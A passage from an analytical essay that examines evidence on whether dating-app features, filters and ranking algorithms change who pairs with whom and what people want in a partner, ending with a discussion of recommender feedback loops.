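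Users' messages suggest that the feature mattered because people had been avoiding anyone who seemed out of reach. Yoo and colleagues used profile details to estimate how likely each pair would have been to match without it. The feature raised a man's chance of writing to an admirer by 5.8 percentage points if a match had looked unlikely and by 2.5 points if the odds had looked average. Women showed the same pattern with smaller increases. For both sexes, the feature clearly increased messages only to admirers who were at least as desirable as the user.

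People may also become more attractive to us once we know they like us. In that case, the heart would have changed how much users wanted their admirers as well as how likely they thought a match was. Yoo and colleagues assume that it changed only the expected chance of success, and they cite mixed evidence on whether romantic interest makes people like someone back. The pattern in the messages doesn't show which explanation is right, because interest from someone who seems out of reach may also be the most flattering. After the first week, the feature no longer clearly increased likes, and its effect on messages was weaker.

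### Dividing sorting between preference and search cost

Yoo and colleagues then built a structural model, which represents users' decisions as equations and estimates the preferences and costs that best explain what they did. In the model, a user sees a profile, decides whether to like it, and then decides whether to write. Leaving out some details, the value of writing is

P × U + (1 − P) × V − c

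where P is the chance of a match, U is the value of a match with this person, V is the value of staying single and continuing to look, and c is the cost of writing. The decision to like someone works in a similar way, with a cost for the worry of not being liked back.

Users may skip a profile because they lack interest or because they fear rejection, and the experiment helps to separate the two. If the heart removes the fear without changing how much the user wants the person, differences in behavior between the two groups show how strong the fear was.

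The researchers used these estimates to rank every possible partner for each user and simulate who would match with whom. They used the Gale-Shapley algorithm for a market without search costs, then added the estimated costs so that people proposed only to those they would have found worth writing to. They ran each version with men proposing and with women proposing, because the side that proposes gets the better result.

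| Simulated couples | Men propose, with costs | Men propose, no costs | Women propose, with costs | Women propose, no costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age gap (years) | 3.95 | 4.61 | 5.10 | 5.27 |
| Education gap (years) | 1.28 | 1.69 | 1.52 | 1.64 |
| Different race | 43% | 58% | 63% | 55% |
| Desirability gap (in thirds) | 1.03 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

Yoo and colleagues separate the effects of preference and search costs on sorting by dividing the gap with search costs by the gap without them. For age, when men propose, the ratio is 3.95 / 4.61, or 86%, so they attribute 86% of sorting to preference and 14% to search costs. By the same method, search costs account for 24% of sorting by education and 26% by race.

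The method behind these percentages leaves out how different couples would be if they paired at random, so the percentages are not really shares of sorting. The spread of ages in the sample suggests that random couples would be about 11 years apart. Search costs reduce the gap by 0.66 years out of a total reduction of about 7 years, or roughly 9% of sorting by age. The correction for race is much larger. Without search costs, 58% of couples are mixed, about the same as with random pairing, so they would account for all of the racial sorting in that simulation.

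The result for race also depends on who proposes. When women propose, removing search costs makes couples more likely to share a race, so the model doesn't support a general claim that search costs keep races apart. The estimates have also changed between drafts. An earlier version, *Search Frictions, Sorting, and Matching in Two-Sided Markets* (Yoo, Yao and colleagues, 2023), attributed 9% of sorting by age, 12% by schooling and 21% by race to search costs. The 2025 paper gives the share for desirability as 88% in its introduction and 12% in its results, but its figures show that search costs make couples less alike in desirability.

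The experiment and the simulations both point to some effect on age, so the evidence that an effect exists is stronger than the evidence for any particular percentage. Preference still seems to matter more. Yoo and colleagues note that Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Ariely could largely reproduce the sorting on another dating site from users' preferences alone, without search costs.

### Browsing without being seen

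Some dating sites show users who has visited their profile, which may also discourage people from looking. In *One-Way Mirrors in Online Dating*, Bapna, Ramaprasad and colleagues tested the effect of removing this deterrent. A large North American site gave half of 100,000 new users a month of anonymous browsing, while the other half still left a record of every visit. The researchers analyzed active, heterosexual users who did not pay for a subscription.

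Women who could browse anonymously viewed 14% more profiles than other women, and men who could do so viewed 8% more than other men. The share of women who viewed at least one person of another race rose from 58% to 61%, which the paper describes as an effect on white women. The share of men who did so didn't clearly change, and neither sex became clearly more likely to write to someone of another race.

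Bapna and colleagues interpret the extra viewing as a loss of inhibition. That may be right, but someone who views 14% more profiles is more likely to come across at least one person of another race even if their interests haven't changed.

Despite the extra browsing, women with the feature averaged 3.5 matches that month, 14% fewer than the 4.1 for other women. (A match was an exchange of at least three messages.) Men's matches fell by 6%, which could be chance. The loss came entirely from conversations that the other person started, which fell by 18.5% for women and 24.7% for men. Women's matches fell more because men started about three-quarters of them.

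When users can see who has visited their profile, a visit can show interest without a message. Women whose visits were visible received an average of 0.63 messages in the month from men whose profiles they had viewed without writing, compared with 0.25 for women who browsed anonymously. Anonymity made it easier for women to look at men's profiles but harder for the men to tell who might welcome a message. Women who browsed anonymously also answered a smaller share of the messages they received, and their matches were no better by the researchers' measures.

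The researchers did not report whether the remaining matches were more or less alike. The experiment still helps explain the result for the heart feature, because the heart let people see that someone was interested in them, while anonymity hid that information. Making it easier to look at different kinds of people may do little to make couples more mixed if nobody becomes more willing to make the first move.

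### What a birthday does to someone's matches

Filters also reduce search costs, but they can have the opposite effect on sorting. Hwang and colleagues point out that Tinder users may have to swipe through many profiles to find someone they like, while Hinge users can save time by filtering. Filters save that time by hiding everyone outside the range the user chose. In a survey, the same researchers found a link between race filters and same-race partners in sparsely populated states.

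*Happy Birthday?* (Otani, 2026) examined age filters at IBJ, the Japanese marriage agency. About 99% of members' saved searches included an age range. Women were much more likely than men to filter by income (77% of saved searches versus 10%) and height (53% versus 21%).

IBJ raises a member's displayed age by one year on their birthday, while the rest of the profile stays the same. Otani made use of this by comparing each member's applications, or requests to meet, in the three months before and after the birthday. The comparison adjusts for how long the person had been a member, because new members attract more attention.

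When a woman turns 36, she leaves the stated age range of men whose upper limit is 35 and enters that of men whose lower limit is 36. On balance, this reduced the number of men whose range included her by 8.3%. For a woman turning 30, the number rose by 6.1%, because more men had a lower limit of 30 than an upper limit of 29.

The total number of applications changed little and often rose, but they came from different people. Women turning 35 received about 0.5 more applications every ten days from older men and 0.1 fewer from younger men. These figures cover only men whose stated age range included the woman both before and after her birthday, so the stated ranges can't explain the shift. The men may have been reacting to the age itself, or using narrower filters in particular searches. IBJ also lets members sort results by age, so the shift may have been an effect of ranking, with the birthday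 moving her to a different place on the list. Otani can't separate these explanations.

IBJ also records engagements. At nine of the ten ages from 31 to 40, applications that women received after their birthday led to fewer engagements than those they received before it. The largest drop, about 22%, was at 35. Most of the loss came before the couple met. Meetings per application fell by about 17%, but pairs who met were as likely to continue as before.

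These results are less certain than those for applications. Engagements were rare, and only the falls at 35 and 36 were clear on their own. The comparison also doesn't adjust for length of membership, which could explain some of the decline. It is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since men's engagements fell at only three of the same ten ages. Women may also behave differently after a birthday, and Otani found that those aged 35 to 42 sent fewer applications.

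Otani also calculated that the pool of possible partners would be about a third larger if everyone ignored age limits. Removing the filter wouldn't necessarily produce a third more couples, because a man who excludes women over 35 might skip most of them if he saw them, and looking at them would leave him less time for everyone else.

### "No preference" on Coffee Meets Bagel

Platforms also have to decide whom to show a user who sets no preference in a filter. Coffee Meets Bagel, an app that at the time sent each user one suggested partner a day, became the best-known example after a BuzzFeed News report that Lefkowitz dates to 2016. An Arab woman had told the app she had no preference about ethnicity, but it kept sending her men who seemed from their names and photographs to be Arab or Muslim.

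When she complained, customer service told her that the app treated "no preference" as meaning she didn't mind being shown the same ethnicity every day. The app therefore sent her men who strongly preferred women of her own ethnicity. It also relied on data showing that people who chose this option still tended to prefer their own group. Dawoon Kang, a co-founder, told BuzzFeed News that the app used these general patterns to get users as many connections as possible until it had enough data on each person.

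Other people's preferences could produce this result even if the app made no assumption about what the woman wanted. Suppose an app has ten Arab women with no preference and ten Arab men who will accept only Arab women. If the app sends each person one suggestion a day, and each man's suggestion must be someone he will accept, it has to show the men these ten women, who in return see only Arab men.

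The report is good evidence that the rule existed, because the company confirmed it, but weak evidence of how often the rule had this effect. The reporter relied on a few friends and colleagues, and nobody counted which profiles the app sent. Lefkowitz's summary, that the app showed users only people of their own race, is too strong, because some of the white women in the report said they saw mostly Asian men. That could happen if many Asian men on the app had said they were open to white women.

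Kang's reasoning makes sense for a new user if the only goal is more connections. It is less convincing for someone who has used the app for months, and one woman said she was still seeing only Asian men after almost three months. Ticking "no preference" can be an instruction as well as a prediction, as the earlier example of the man who ticks it showed. The app treated the answer as missing data and filled it in from other people's behavior. Whether this affected marriages is a separate question, and Hwang and colleagues found no link between the app's local popularity and same-race marriage.

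### What nobody has tested

There seems to be no published field experiment that removed a platform's race filter, or changed its ranking, and then measured how alike the resulting pairs were. Grindr pledged to remove its race filter after Black Lives Matter protests, but a before-and-after comparison would also reflect whatever else changed at the time. The available evidence comes from simulations and from studies in which people choose among invented profiles.

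In *An Agent-based Model to Evaluate Interventions on Online Dating Platforms*, Ionescu, Hannák and Joseph (2021) simulated a dating site to address a disagreement among researchers. Hutson and colleagues had argued that changes to filters and other features could reduce same-race pairing, while Anderson and colleagues had argued that giving people more chances to meet would not necessarily reduce it, because many would still prefer their own race. The simulated site starts with 300 users of two races and adds four more each day. Users search, exchange messages, meet and break up according to rules based partly on earlier research.

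In the simulation, the changes reduced racial homogamy in long-term relationships by at most 10%, and those that worked tended to conflict with the platform's profits. The effect depended on what the researchers assumed about the surrounding society, so both sides of the disagreement could be partly right. A simulation can't show which assumptions fit real daters.

In *Not Just a Preference*, Ma and Gajos (2022) asked volunteers to judge 15 invented profiles on an imitation dating site. The profiles showed five Asian, five Black and five white people, with computer-generated faces that raters had found about equally attractive. The researchers paired Black and white profiles that suited the volunteer equally well, then counted how often the volunteer liked only one of the two. Of the 1,907 people in the analysis, 1,338 said race had not been important to their decisions.

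In that group, people using an ordinary swipe design chose only the white profile more often than only the Black one, by an average of 4.3 percentage points. When the site showed a profile's answers before its name and photograph, the difference fell to 1.2 points. Another design also put the photograph last, then let people reconsider after seeing a compatibility score, but it did not clearly reduce the difference, so the benefit of reordering the profile is uncertain. The volunteers also knew that no date would follow, and nobody could reject them.

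### Whether changed matches become changed couples

A serious objection to the evidence from apps is that it measures messages rather than relationships. The company behind the heart experiment believed that an exchange of three messages was a good sign that two people would meet, and Yoo and colleagues required four. They could not see whether anyone met, and they say they could not measure effects on marriage.

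A feature that creates more mixed matches can increase the share of mixed couples even if dissimilar pairs break up more often. Suppose it raises the share of matches that are mixed from 57% to 61%, and mixed matches are half as likely as others to become relationships. Mixed couples would then make up 44% of relationships instead of 40%. The increase would disappear only if the extra matches were much less likely to become relationships than the mixed matches that would have formed anyway. They might be, because they include people who would not have written without a prompt. But both people had already shown some interest, which isn't true of most first messages.

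Otani's data provide the most direct evidence on this point. For women aged 31 to 40, the share of applications that came from older men rose by 3.0 percentage points after a birthday. Among applications that led to engagements, that share rose by 2.5 points, a less precise estimate. Most of the change in who applied therefore seems to have lasted through to engagement. But IBJ's members pay substantial fees to find a spouse, and counselors follow their progress, so a similar change on a casual app could fade before anyone formed a relationship.

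## Whether platforms change what people want

The third premise is that experience on a platform changes what people want, and not only whom they meet and pair off with.

### A test for preference change

A platform has changed someone's preferences if their experience on it causes a lasting change in what they choose or say they want, given the same options and the same beliefs about who would accept them.

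Each part of the test rules out another explanation. Suppose that in January Clara likes one in twenty of the teachers an app shows her, and in June she likes one in five. Her options may have improved because the app has learned to pick teachers who suit her better. Some teachers may have written to her, so she now expects others to be interested. Or she may have had a lonely month. Clara's preferences have changed only if she now places a different value on a match with a teacher.

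How long the difference must last is a matter of judgment, but several months seems reasonable because the effects of a busy week or a run of bad dates would usually have faded by then.

If Clara had never dated a teacher before, she may also have discovered a taste she already had. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026), an economics paper, models how people learn what they value by trying things. In the model, what they learn depends on which traits tended to appear together in their past options. If every tall man an app shows a woman is also a lawyer, she can enjoy several dates without learning whether she likes tall men or lawyers. A ranking could therefore affect what people learn about their tastes, even if those tastes stay fixed.

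If the app only helped Clara discover a taste she already had, she would still pass the test, because she would choose differently from the same options and keep doing so. To distinguish discovery from a change in taste, researchers would need to know whether she would have enjoyed a date with a teacher before she first opened the app.

### OkCupid's false match percentages

OkCupid gives each pair of members a compatibility percentage based on their answers to its questions. In an experiment that Rudder described in 2014, the company told some pairs with a real score of 30% that they were a 90% match, and told some real 90% matches that they scored 30%. It then counted how often the two people exchanged at least four messages, its internal measure of a real conversation. CNNMoney's *OkCupid set up bad dates in 'an experiment'* gives the chance that a first message led to a conversation:

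| Real match percentage | Shown as 30% | Shown as 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 17% |
| 90% | 16% | 20% |

Displaying a 90% match instead of 30% added seven percentage points for poor matches and four for good ones. Actual compatibility added six points when the site displayed 30% and three when it displayed 90%. The displayed score therefore made about as much difference as actual compatibility, but Rudder gives no sample sizes, so the precision of these figures is unknown.

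Rudder asked whether the suggestion alone causes people to "actually like each other" and answered that, as far as OkCupid could measure, it does. But OkCupid measured messages, and people may put more effort into a conversation without liking the other person more. Someone who trusts the site has a reason to keep talking to a supposed 90% match after a dull start. One user commented under the post that she had spent two hours at a time talking to high-percentage matches who bored her, hoping things would improve.

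The label probably also changed how likely people thought they were to be accepted, since both members of a pair saw the false number and each had reason to think the other would be interested. The test requires those beliefs to stay the same, so the experiment fails that part of it.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the effect lasted. OkCupid told users the correct percentages when the experiment ended, so it could have checked whether pairs then lost interest, but Rudder reports no such comparison. Even lasting interest would have been in one particular person, who might have been nothing like the people they usually liked.

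Labels can affect how people rate something they have already experienced, at least in music. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), participants heard songs along with a system's prediction of whether they would like them, then rated each song from 1 to 9. When the system predicted dislike, people rated the same songs lower if its predictions were usually right than if they were usually wrong. There was no such difference when it predicted that they would like a song. Participants had just heard the music, so reluctance to try it can't explain their ratings. A false match percentage might similarly affect how people judge a first date, but these participants rated the songs within moments, and they may have adjusted their ratings without enjoying the songs any less.

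### A compatibility badge and a familiar face

Agudo and Matute (2021), in *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions*, compared an open recommendation with a hidden one. Participants first took a sham personality test, and all received the same report, presented as personal. They then viewed photographs of possible partners for one second each and rated from 1 to 9 how willing they would be to message eight people.

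For one group, four of the eight people had a badge that read "+90% compatibility". Another group saw no badges, but four of the eight faces had each appeared five times among the earlier photographs. The researchers rotated the photographs between roles, so better-looking faces couldn't explain the results.

They report the effects as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. In their first dating experiment, with 280 people, repetition raised ratings by *d* = 0.24. If ratings follow a bell curve, an average repeated face would score higher than about 59% of new faces. In the second, which used different photographs and had about 100 people in each dating group, the effect was *d* = 0.41, which raises that figure to about 66%. The badge had no statistically significant effect in either experiment (*d* = 0.24, *p* = .083, and *d* = 0.21, *p* = .097).

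Agudo and Matute conclude that covert influence works on dating decisions and that people are more resistant to explicit advice about them. The evidence for covert influence is better than the evidence for resistance. In the first experiment, the estimated effects of the badge (explicit advice) and repetition (covert influence) were equally large, and the overall test for a difference between groups was not significant (p = .087). The p-values for the badge also seem to include a strict correction for multiple comparisons, without which the reported test statistics would give values below .01. The badge probably had a small effect, which would fit what happened on OkCupid. The second experiment gives firmer evidence that the two methods work differently in dating and in politics, where the badge had the larger effect on whom people would vote for.

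The effect of repeated faces comes closer to passing the test than the effect of false percentages. The options were the same on average, and having seen a face before gives little reason to expect a warmer reply from that person, so the effect seems to be something like a change in liking. But the people in the photographs were fictitious, so the ratings had no consequences. Participants also rated the faces minutes after seeing them, and nobody checked whether they still preferred those faces the next day.

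The result also concerns particular faces. To change what kind of partner someone wants, familiarity with a few faces would have to make similar faces more attractive too, which these experiments didn't test. Popularity bias doesn't automatically produce this kind of familiarity either, because it shows one person to many viewers, whereas the experiments showed each viewer the same person many times.

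### After a reply to someone of another race

The sociologist Kevin Lewis studied what real daters did after an unexpected contact. His 2013 study, *The Limits of Racial Prejudice*, covered 126,134 American OkCupid users over two and a half months, according to Kiderra's *Race and Romance, Online*. He included only heterosexual contacts between people who identified with only one of the site's five largest racial categories. For each pair, he looked at the first message and the first reply.

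Most online daters wrote to members of their own race, but they were just as likely to answer a message from someone of another race, according to *online dating study shows racial prejudices can be easily altered* (2013). Those who replied to someone of another race then started more interracial contacts themselves. Global Dating Insights' *racial barriers in online dating are breakable* (2013) puts the increase in interracial exchanges at 115%. The new openness applied to the racial group of the person who had written to them, according to KPBS's *How To Make Online Dating Less Segregated, In One Easy Step*, and people returned to their old habits in about a week.

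Lewis doesn't think anyone's tastes changed. "It's not that people's levels of prejudice are changing," he said in remarks that Fox News quoted. In his view, people avoid writing to people of other races because they expect no interest, which he calls "pre-emptive discrimination". When someone of another race writes to them, they learn they were wrong and take more chances. The equal reply rates support this, because someone who answers a message runs little risk of rejection. The change was also largest when a person heard from another race for the first time, which is when they would learn the most from a message.

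Expectations alone could produce both the increase and its end, even if people's tastes stayed the same. Lena, for example, has the impression that one in twenty men from another group is interested in women like her. When one writes to her, her estimate rises to two in twenty-one, or 9.5%, nearly double. If the next twenty men from that group show no interest, it falls to two in forty-one, just under 5%.

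The study was not designed to find out why people behaved this way, and there are other explanations. Feeling adventurous one week may lead a woman both to answer a man of another race and to write to others like him. Lewis had only the sender, receiver and time of each message, so he also couldn't see which profiles OkCupid was showing her. If the site responded to her reply by showing her more men from that group, she may have written to them because her options had changed.

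The result fails the test on any of these readings, because the change was in beliefs, options or mood, and it lasted about a week. Lewis is still hopeful, since a person who becomes more open may write to someone else, who then becomes more open too. The chain would continue only if each reply led to at least one more reply by another person before the effect wore off.

Longer contact may have more lasting effects. In *Do interracial friendships increase the odds of having an interracial romantic relationship*, Dryburgh, Juvonen and colleagues link early interracial friendships to interracial romances later in adolescence. A friendship involves far more shared experience than one reply on a dating site. But friends also introduce each other to people they know, so even here a change in whom young people date could come from whom they meet rather than from a change in what they want.

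### Getting pickier while swiping

Using an app could also change how many people someone is willing to consider. Pronk and Denissen, in *A Rejection Mind-Set*, tested this with single, heterosexual people aged 18 to 30, who accepted or rejected photographs one at a time. Across three studies, the chance of accepting a photograph fell by an average of 27% from the first to the last.

The researchers showed the photographs in random order, so the later ones were no worse on average. In one study, 158 people sent in their own pictures, judged other participants, and received the email address of anyone they matched with. Acceptance fell there too, by about 29%, and women's chance of a match fell by 70% over the session. In another study, with invented partners, only women became pickier.

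To find out why acceptance fell, Pronk and Denissen asked people in the study with invented partners about their experience after every ten photographs. As the task went on, people grew less satisfied with the pictures and more pessimistic about how many of those pictured would accept them. Statistically, these two changes accounted for the whole fall in acceptance. But participants answered the questions after making the choices their answers were supposed to explain, so someone may have reported low satisfaction because they had just rejected nine people out of ten.

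The test excludes the pessimism because it is a change in beliefs. The falling satisfaction is more interesting, because people were judging equally attractive sets of photographs more harshly. It may reflect tiredness, or a growing hope that someone better will come next. The researchers measured it within a single sitting, so they could not show that it lasts. Rios and colleagues, who found that people become choosier after a match, could not show a lasting change either. A person can also become choosier about everyone while still preferring the same kinds of people.

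Past rejections, rather than the number of photographs seen, may cause the decline in acceptance. When Pronk and Denissen separated the two, only past rejections predicted more rejection. They treat this result cautiously because the two numbers rise together. If it is right, a ranking that began with people the user liked might prevent much of the decline.

At least one experiment measured an effect after a longer delay. Catalina Toma and Jonathan D'Angelo had 152 undergraduates choose a potential partner from either 6 or 24 profiles, and allowed only some of them to reverse their choice (Medical Xpress, 2017). A week later, those who had chosen from 24 were less satisfied with their choice and more likely to change it. Those in this group who could reverse their choice were the least satisfied. But students with 24 profiles knew of more alternatives, and D'Angelo attributes the result to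 regret about them, so the students' idea of a good partner may not have changed.

Months of app use might change people's preferences more than one session does, but few researchers have studied this. In *Problematic Online Dating*, Thomas, Dörfler and colleagues (2025) reviewed 32 quantitative studies of harmful or compulsive app use. Only three were randomized experiments, and every survey measured people's use of the apps only once. The review also mentions a few longitudinal studies that link problematic use with decision fatigue or emotional exhaustion. But exhausted users might like fewer people, or settle for someone they would once have declined, even if their preferences haven't changed.

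### The same people, years apart

What people say they want in a partner changes over the years. *Stability and Change of Individual Differences in Ideal Partner Preferences* (Driebe, Stern and colleagues, 2023) followed up 204 people who had taken part in a Berlin speed-dating study in 2006. About 13 years later, they again rated how important 58 characteristics were in an ideal partner.

The researchers grouped the characteristics into eight dimensions, such as warmth, attractiveness and status. For each dimension, they calculated a correlation that shows how well people kept their rank relative to one another. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone's rank stayed the same, and 0 that the earlier answers were no help in predicting the later ones. The table compares the average correlation with results that Driebe and colleagues collected from earlier studies.

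| Time between the two surveys | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 3 weeks | .85 |
| 3 months | .82 |
| 5 months | .65 |
| 27 months | .55 |
| 3 years (two studies) | .51 and .35 |
| 13 years | .42 |

The studies used different people and questionnaires, so the decline isn't a smooth curve. Some of the decline is also noise, since people don't give exactly the same answers even after three weeks. But much of the change happens in the first few years, when someone might easily use several dating apps.

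The average ratings moved much less. On a five-point scale, the importance of status and resources rose from 2.74 to 2.88, and that of attractiveness fell from 3.64 to 3.55. Ideals were less stable among people who had had a child or wanted one (average correlation .32) than among the others (.54), so family life is one plausible reason for the changes. If researchers found that app users' ideals had shifted over several years, they could not attribute the shift to the app without knowing how much similar people would have changed anyway.

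People are also poor judges of how their own ideals have changed. Driebe and colleagues asked participants how their ideals had changed since 2006 and compared the answers with the two sets of ratings. The average correlation between perceived and actual change was only .20. People tended to believe that status had become less important to them, when it had become more important. They were much more accurate about whether they cared more about family.

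This makes it hard to rely on what users say about a platform's effect on them. Ji (2026), in *Constructing intimacy in algorithm mediated online dating*, interviewed 27 Chinese adults born in the 1990s and asked, among other things, whether recommendations influenced their criteria for a partner. One man said he kept seeing the same type of woman, as if the platform already knew his preferences. He used to stop scrolling when he found someone interesting, but later kept thinking the next person might be better. Another man felt that the system assumed he should want a younger woman and was reminding him what kind of person to look for.

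These interviews suggest how an app could change what people want, by narrowing what they see or by presenting a social norm as a recommendation, but they can't establish that this happened. The man who felt pushed toward younger women noticed the pressure and seemed to resent it, which is some evidence that he had not adopted the preference.

### Trends in stated preferences and filter settings

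Large platforms have years of data on what their members say they want, but a trend in these answers doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has changed their mind. *Computational Courtship* (Dinh, Gildersleve and colleagues, 2018) analyzed data on 149,440 people who joined eHarmony in the UK between 2007 and 2018. New members gave more and more weight to a partner's income and education in the early years, then less from about 2013. The researchers had expected education to become more important because people achieve it rather than inherit it. The earliest figures are unreliable because the data include only 50 people for 2007 and 133 for 2008.

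eHarmony's ranking can't have caused this trend directly. Members answered the questions when they registered, before they had seen any of the site's recommendations, and each year's figures came from different people. Some may have used other dating sites first, but the researchers connect the early rise in the importance of income with the financial crisis. Attitudes to money and education could have shifted across the whole country without any help from dating platforms.

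The kind of people who join a platform can also change. Hwang and colleagues point out that people may choose platforms that suit their preferences. Suppose 40 of every 100 people who would join a site consider a partner's education very important, and a new app with an education filter attracts 20 of those 40. Of the 80 who still join the old site, 20 care strongly about education. The share has fallen from 40% to 25%, even though none of the 100 people changed their preferences.

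Following the same members would solve that problem. Platforms save filter settings automatically, but there seems to be no published study that tracks the same people's settings over months, and people change their filters for many reasons besides a change in what they want. Nader and Lee (2022), in *Folk Theories and User Strategies on Dating Apps*, studied Reddit posts and surveyed 298 Tinder users to learn how people thought the algorithm worked and what they did about it. Some broadened their filters to get more matches. *Algorithmic Matchmaking*, a slide presentation on these workarounds, reports that among people who used them, 52% had changed their location and 41% their age settings to see more profiles.

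A man who raises his upper age limit from 35 to 45 may be hoping that the app will show him to more women of 30. Likes are also weak evidence of what people want, since some Tinder users worried that the algorithm would penalize them for being too picky, and others tried to train it on their tastes. If people swipe partly to influence the software, a change in their swiping may reflect a new belief about how it works rather than a new preference.

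Product design also affects users' filter settings. On Hinge, a woman who cancels her subscription may lose her height filter but still want a tall partner.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies passes the whole test. They give good reason to think that labels, repetition and recent experience affect whom people pursue in the short term, but much less that platforms lastingly change what people want. The evidence for lasting change could be weak because platforms don't cause it, or because nobody has measured it properly.

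A proper experiment would randomly assign new members to different rankings for several months. One ranking could show each member mostly people similar to those they had already liked, and the other could show a wider variety. Both would show the same number of profiles, so seeing more people couldn't explain a difference between the groups.

The researchers would measure preferences away from the platform, before members started using it and again some months after the rankings had stopped differing. All participants would judge the same set of real single people, each of whom had already agreed to meet any participant for coffee. This would give participants the same options and remove most of the fear of rejection. Participants would also rate what they wanted in a partner, and some would go on the dates. The researchers could then compare what participants said they wanted, whom they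 chose and whom they liked after meeting.

If members shown a narrow range of people preferred that kind of person more than the other group did, the ranking would have changed their preferences or helped them discover some. If the two groups differed on the app but made the same choices in the test, the ranking would have affected only their options or expectations. Because members would be assigned to the groups at random, the changes that come with age and parenthood should affect both groups equally.

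The experiment would have to follow people who found partners and left the platform. People often adjust their ideals to fit the partner they have, so a ranking that produced more relationships could change preferences this way too. Surveying only the members who stayed would miss this effect and compare two groups that were no longer alike.

The experiment would not have to be very large. An effect of a tenth of a standard deviation would be about half the size of the average rise in the importance of status that Driebe and colleagues found over 13 years. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 1,570 people per group if they surveyed everyone once. If they also surveyed everyone at the start, and answers were as stable as in the five-month study, they would need about 900 per group. If half the participants dropped out, they would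 have to start with about 3,600 people in total, less than half a percent of the active users of the app that Rios and colleagues studied.

The obstacles to testing whether platforms change what people want are mostly practical. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems in general, notes that platforms' policies and short observation periods limit experiments with real users. It also notes that large experiments on political attitudes have reached opposite conclusions, some finding no short-term effect. Research on other kinds of recommendation therefore gives no firm prediction for dating. Dating companies already assign members to different rankings to see which produces more matches. To learn whether a ranking changes what people want, they would also have to survey those members months later, including those who had deleted the app.

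## How a ranking system learns from its own effects

CoupLink's daily updates confirm the fourth premise in its simplest form, because members' changed choices do train the next ranking. It is less clear whether those choices reveal anything new about the members.

A feedback loop occurs when a system's outputs change the data it learns from next. In one kind, a platform's records partly reflect whom it chose to show, but it may treat them as a record of taste even though nobody's taste has changed. In another, what members see changes what they want, and the platform then records that change correctly.

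### One early error, two outcomes

Suppose an app's members like people from each of two groups 30% of the time. The app shows profiles from each group 100 times and records 33 likes for the first group and 27 for the second. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about four times in ten.

If the app now shows only the group with the higher rate, the first group gets every later view. After 900 more views at the true rate, it has 303 likes from 1,000 views, or 30.3%. The second group stays at 27% because nobody sees its members any more. About one time in six, an unlucky streak pushes the first group's rate below 27% and the app switches. Switching doesn't solve the problem, because whichever group the app finally drops keeps a figure that is too low.

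Now suppose that seeing more of the first group makes the app's members like it more, and the true rate rises to 33%. Repetition had this effect for individual faces in Agudo and Matute's experiments. Members would now prefer a group that the app first favored by accident.

| | App's record, first group | App's record, second group | True rate, first group | True rate, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
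| Loop in the data only | 30% | 27% | 30% | 30% |
| Tastes move as well | 33% | 27% | 33% | 30% |

The first group does better in the app's records in both cases. To find out which case applies, the developers would have to show people from the second group again.

### How a majority's habits reach a minority

Collaborative filtering can spread such errors from one member to another because it relies on other members' records. Suppose 100 men have liked Dana, 90 from a majority and 10 from a minority. Ruth appeals to 10% of the majority men and 60% of the minority men, so 15 of the 100 like her. A new man from the minority joins and likes Dana. From that one like, the app estimates his chance of liking Ruth at 15%, when it is really 60%. If enough other women score higher, he never sees Ruth, and the app never gets the like that would have set him apart from the majority.

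The developer Ben Berman and the designer Miguel Perez made a game about this, Monster Match, according to The Next Web's *This game reveals the hidden racial bias of dating app algorithms* (2019). Players create a monster and swipe on other monsters, while collaborative filtering decides which ones they see. Berman's essay about the game, *It's Not You, It's The Algorithm*, argues that an app's earliest and most numerous users have an outsize influence on what later users see. He also reports a simulation in which the loop improved matches for majority users while making them worse for minority users, but he gives no figures.

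The game's code is public, so anyone can check that the mechanism works as Berman describes, but the game can't show how strong the effect is on a real app. Berman writes that almost all apps use collaborative filtering. CoupLink's system, the only one whose design is public in any detail, also uses what members enter at registration. That information could help it tell a new minority member from the majority before his first swipe.

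Berman suggests a reset button that clears a user's history of likes. This would help someone whose early swipes misrepresented their tastes. But it would also return the man in the example to the point where the app has the least evidence that he differs from the majority.

### Simulated users whose tastes never change

The best-known study of the loop, *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017), simulated 100 users with fixed tastes who each chose one new item, such as a film, in every round. Users weighed an item's appeal against its place on their list, so the tenth item had to be more than six times as appealing as the first to be chosen over it.

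The researchers compared four common types of algorithm, including collaborative filtering, with random recommendations and with an ideal system that had access to everyone's true tastes. In one version, each algorithm trained once, after 50 rounds of random recommendations. In the other, it trained after 10 rounds and then again in every later round, using all the choices so far.

Chaney and colleagues measured how alike two users had become by how much their choices overlapped. When the system was trained only once, similar users became slightly more alike than under the ideal system, but the difference then faded. With repeated training, the difference kept growing, and users were no better off. The users who benefited least from the recommendations had generally become the most like their nearest neighbor. Users' tastes were fixed, so all of these effects came from training the system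 on choices it had already influenced.

*T-RECS* (2021), which introduced a software tool for such simulations, repeated the study from its published description, running each algorithm 400 times. The results were similar, and repeated training again made users much more alike. But the description was ambiguous in places, and the researchers chose the interpretation that gave results closest to the original, which weakens the confirmation.

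In another version, the people who made the items responded to what users chose. Each maker's range narrowed over time, even when recommendations were random. Something similar could happen in dating if members copied the photographs that seemed to do well, leaving less variety to rank.

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, studied how repeated recommendations affect a minority group. They started with real film ratings from 4,331 men and 1,709 women, then added simulated choices over 20 rounds of recommendations. The mix of genres in the women's records moved toward that of the original population, which was mostly men, and it moved further from its starting point than the men's did.

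Mansoury and colleagues stress that the system's picture of people's tastes changed, but the tastes themselves did not. Their method probably exaggerates even that change, because the simulated users chose items by their place on the list, whatever the genre. A simulated woman who disliked action films would have "chosen" them whenever the algorithm put them at the top, while a real user would have resisted more.

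Unlike films, people on a dating platform can also turn down those who choose them, which limits how far a ranking system reinforces popularity. On the Korean platform, popular women accepted a smaller share of their messages than other women did. If a platform ranks by the chance of a mutual like, a woman who is too busy to reply should fall in the ranking the next time the platform retrains its model. The simulations of Chaney and Mansoury leave out rejection, so their results may not carry over to a platform that predicts replies well. They fit better where a platform ranks mainly by whom the viewer will like.

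### Nader's argument about race

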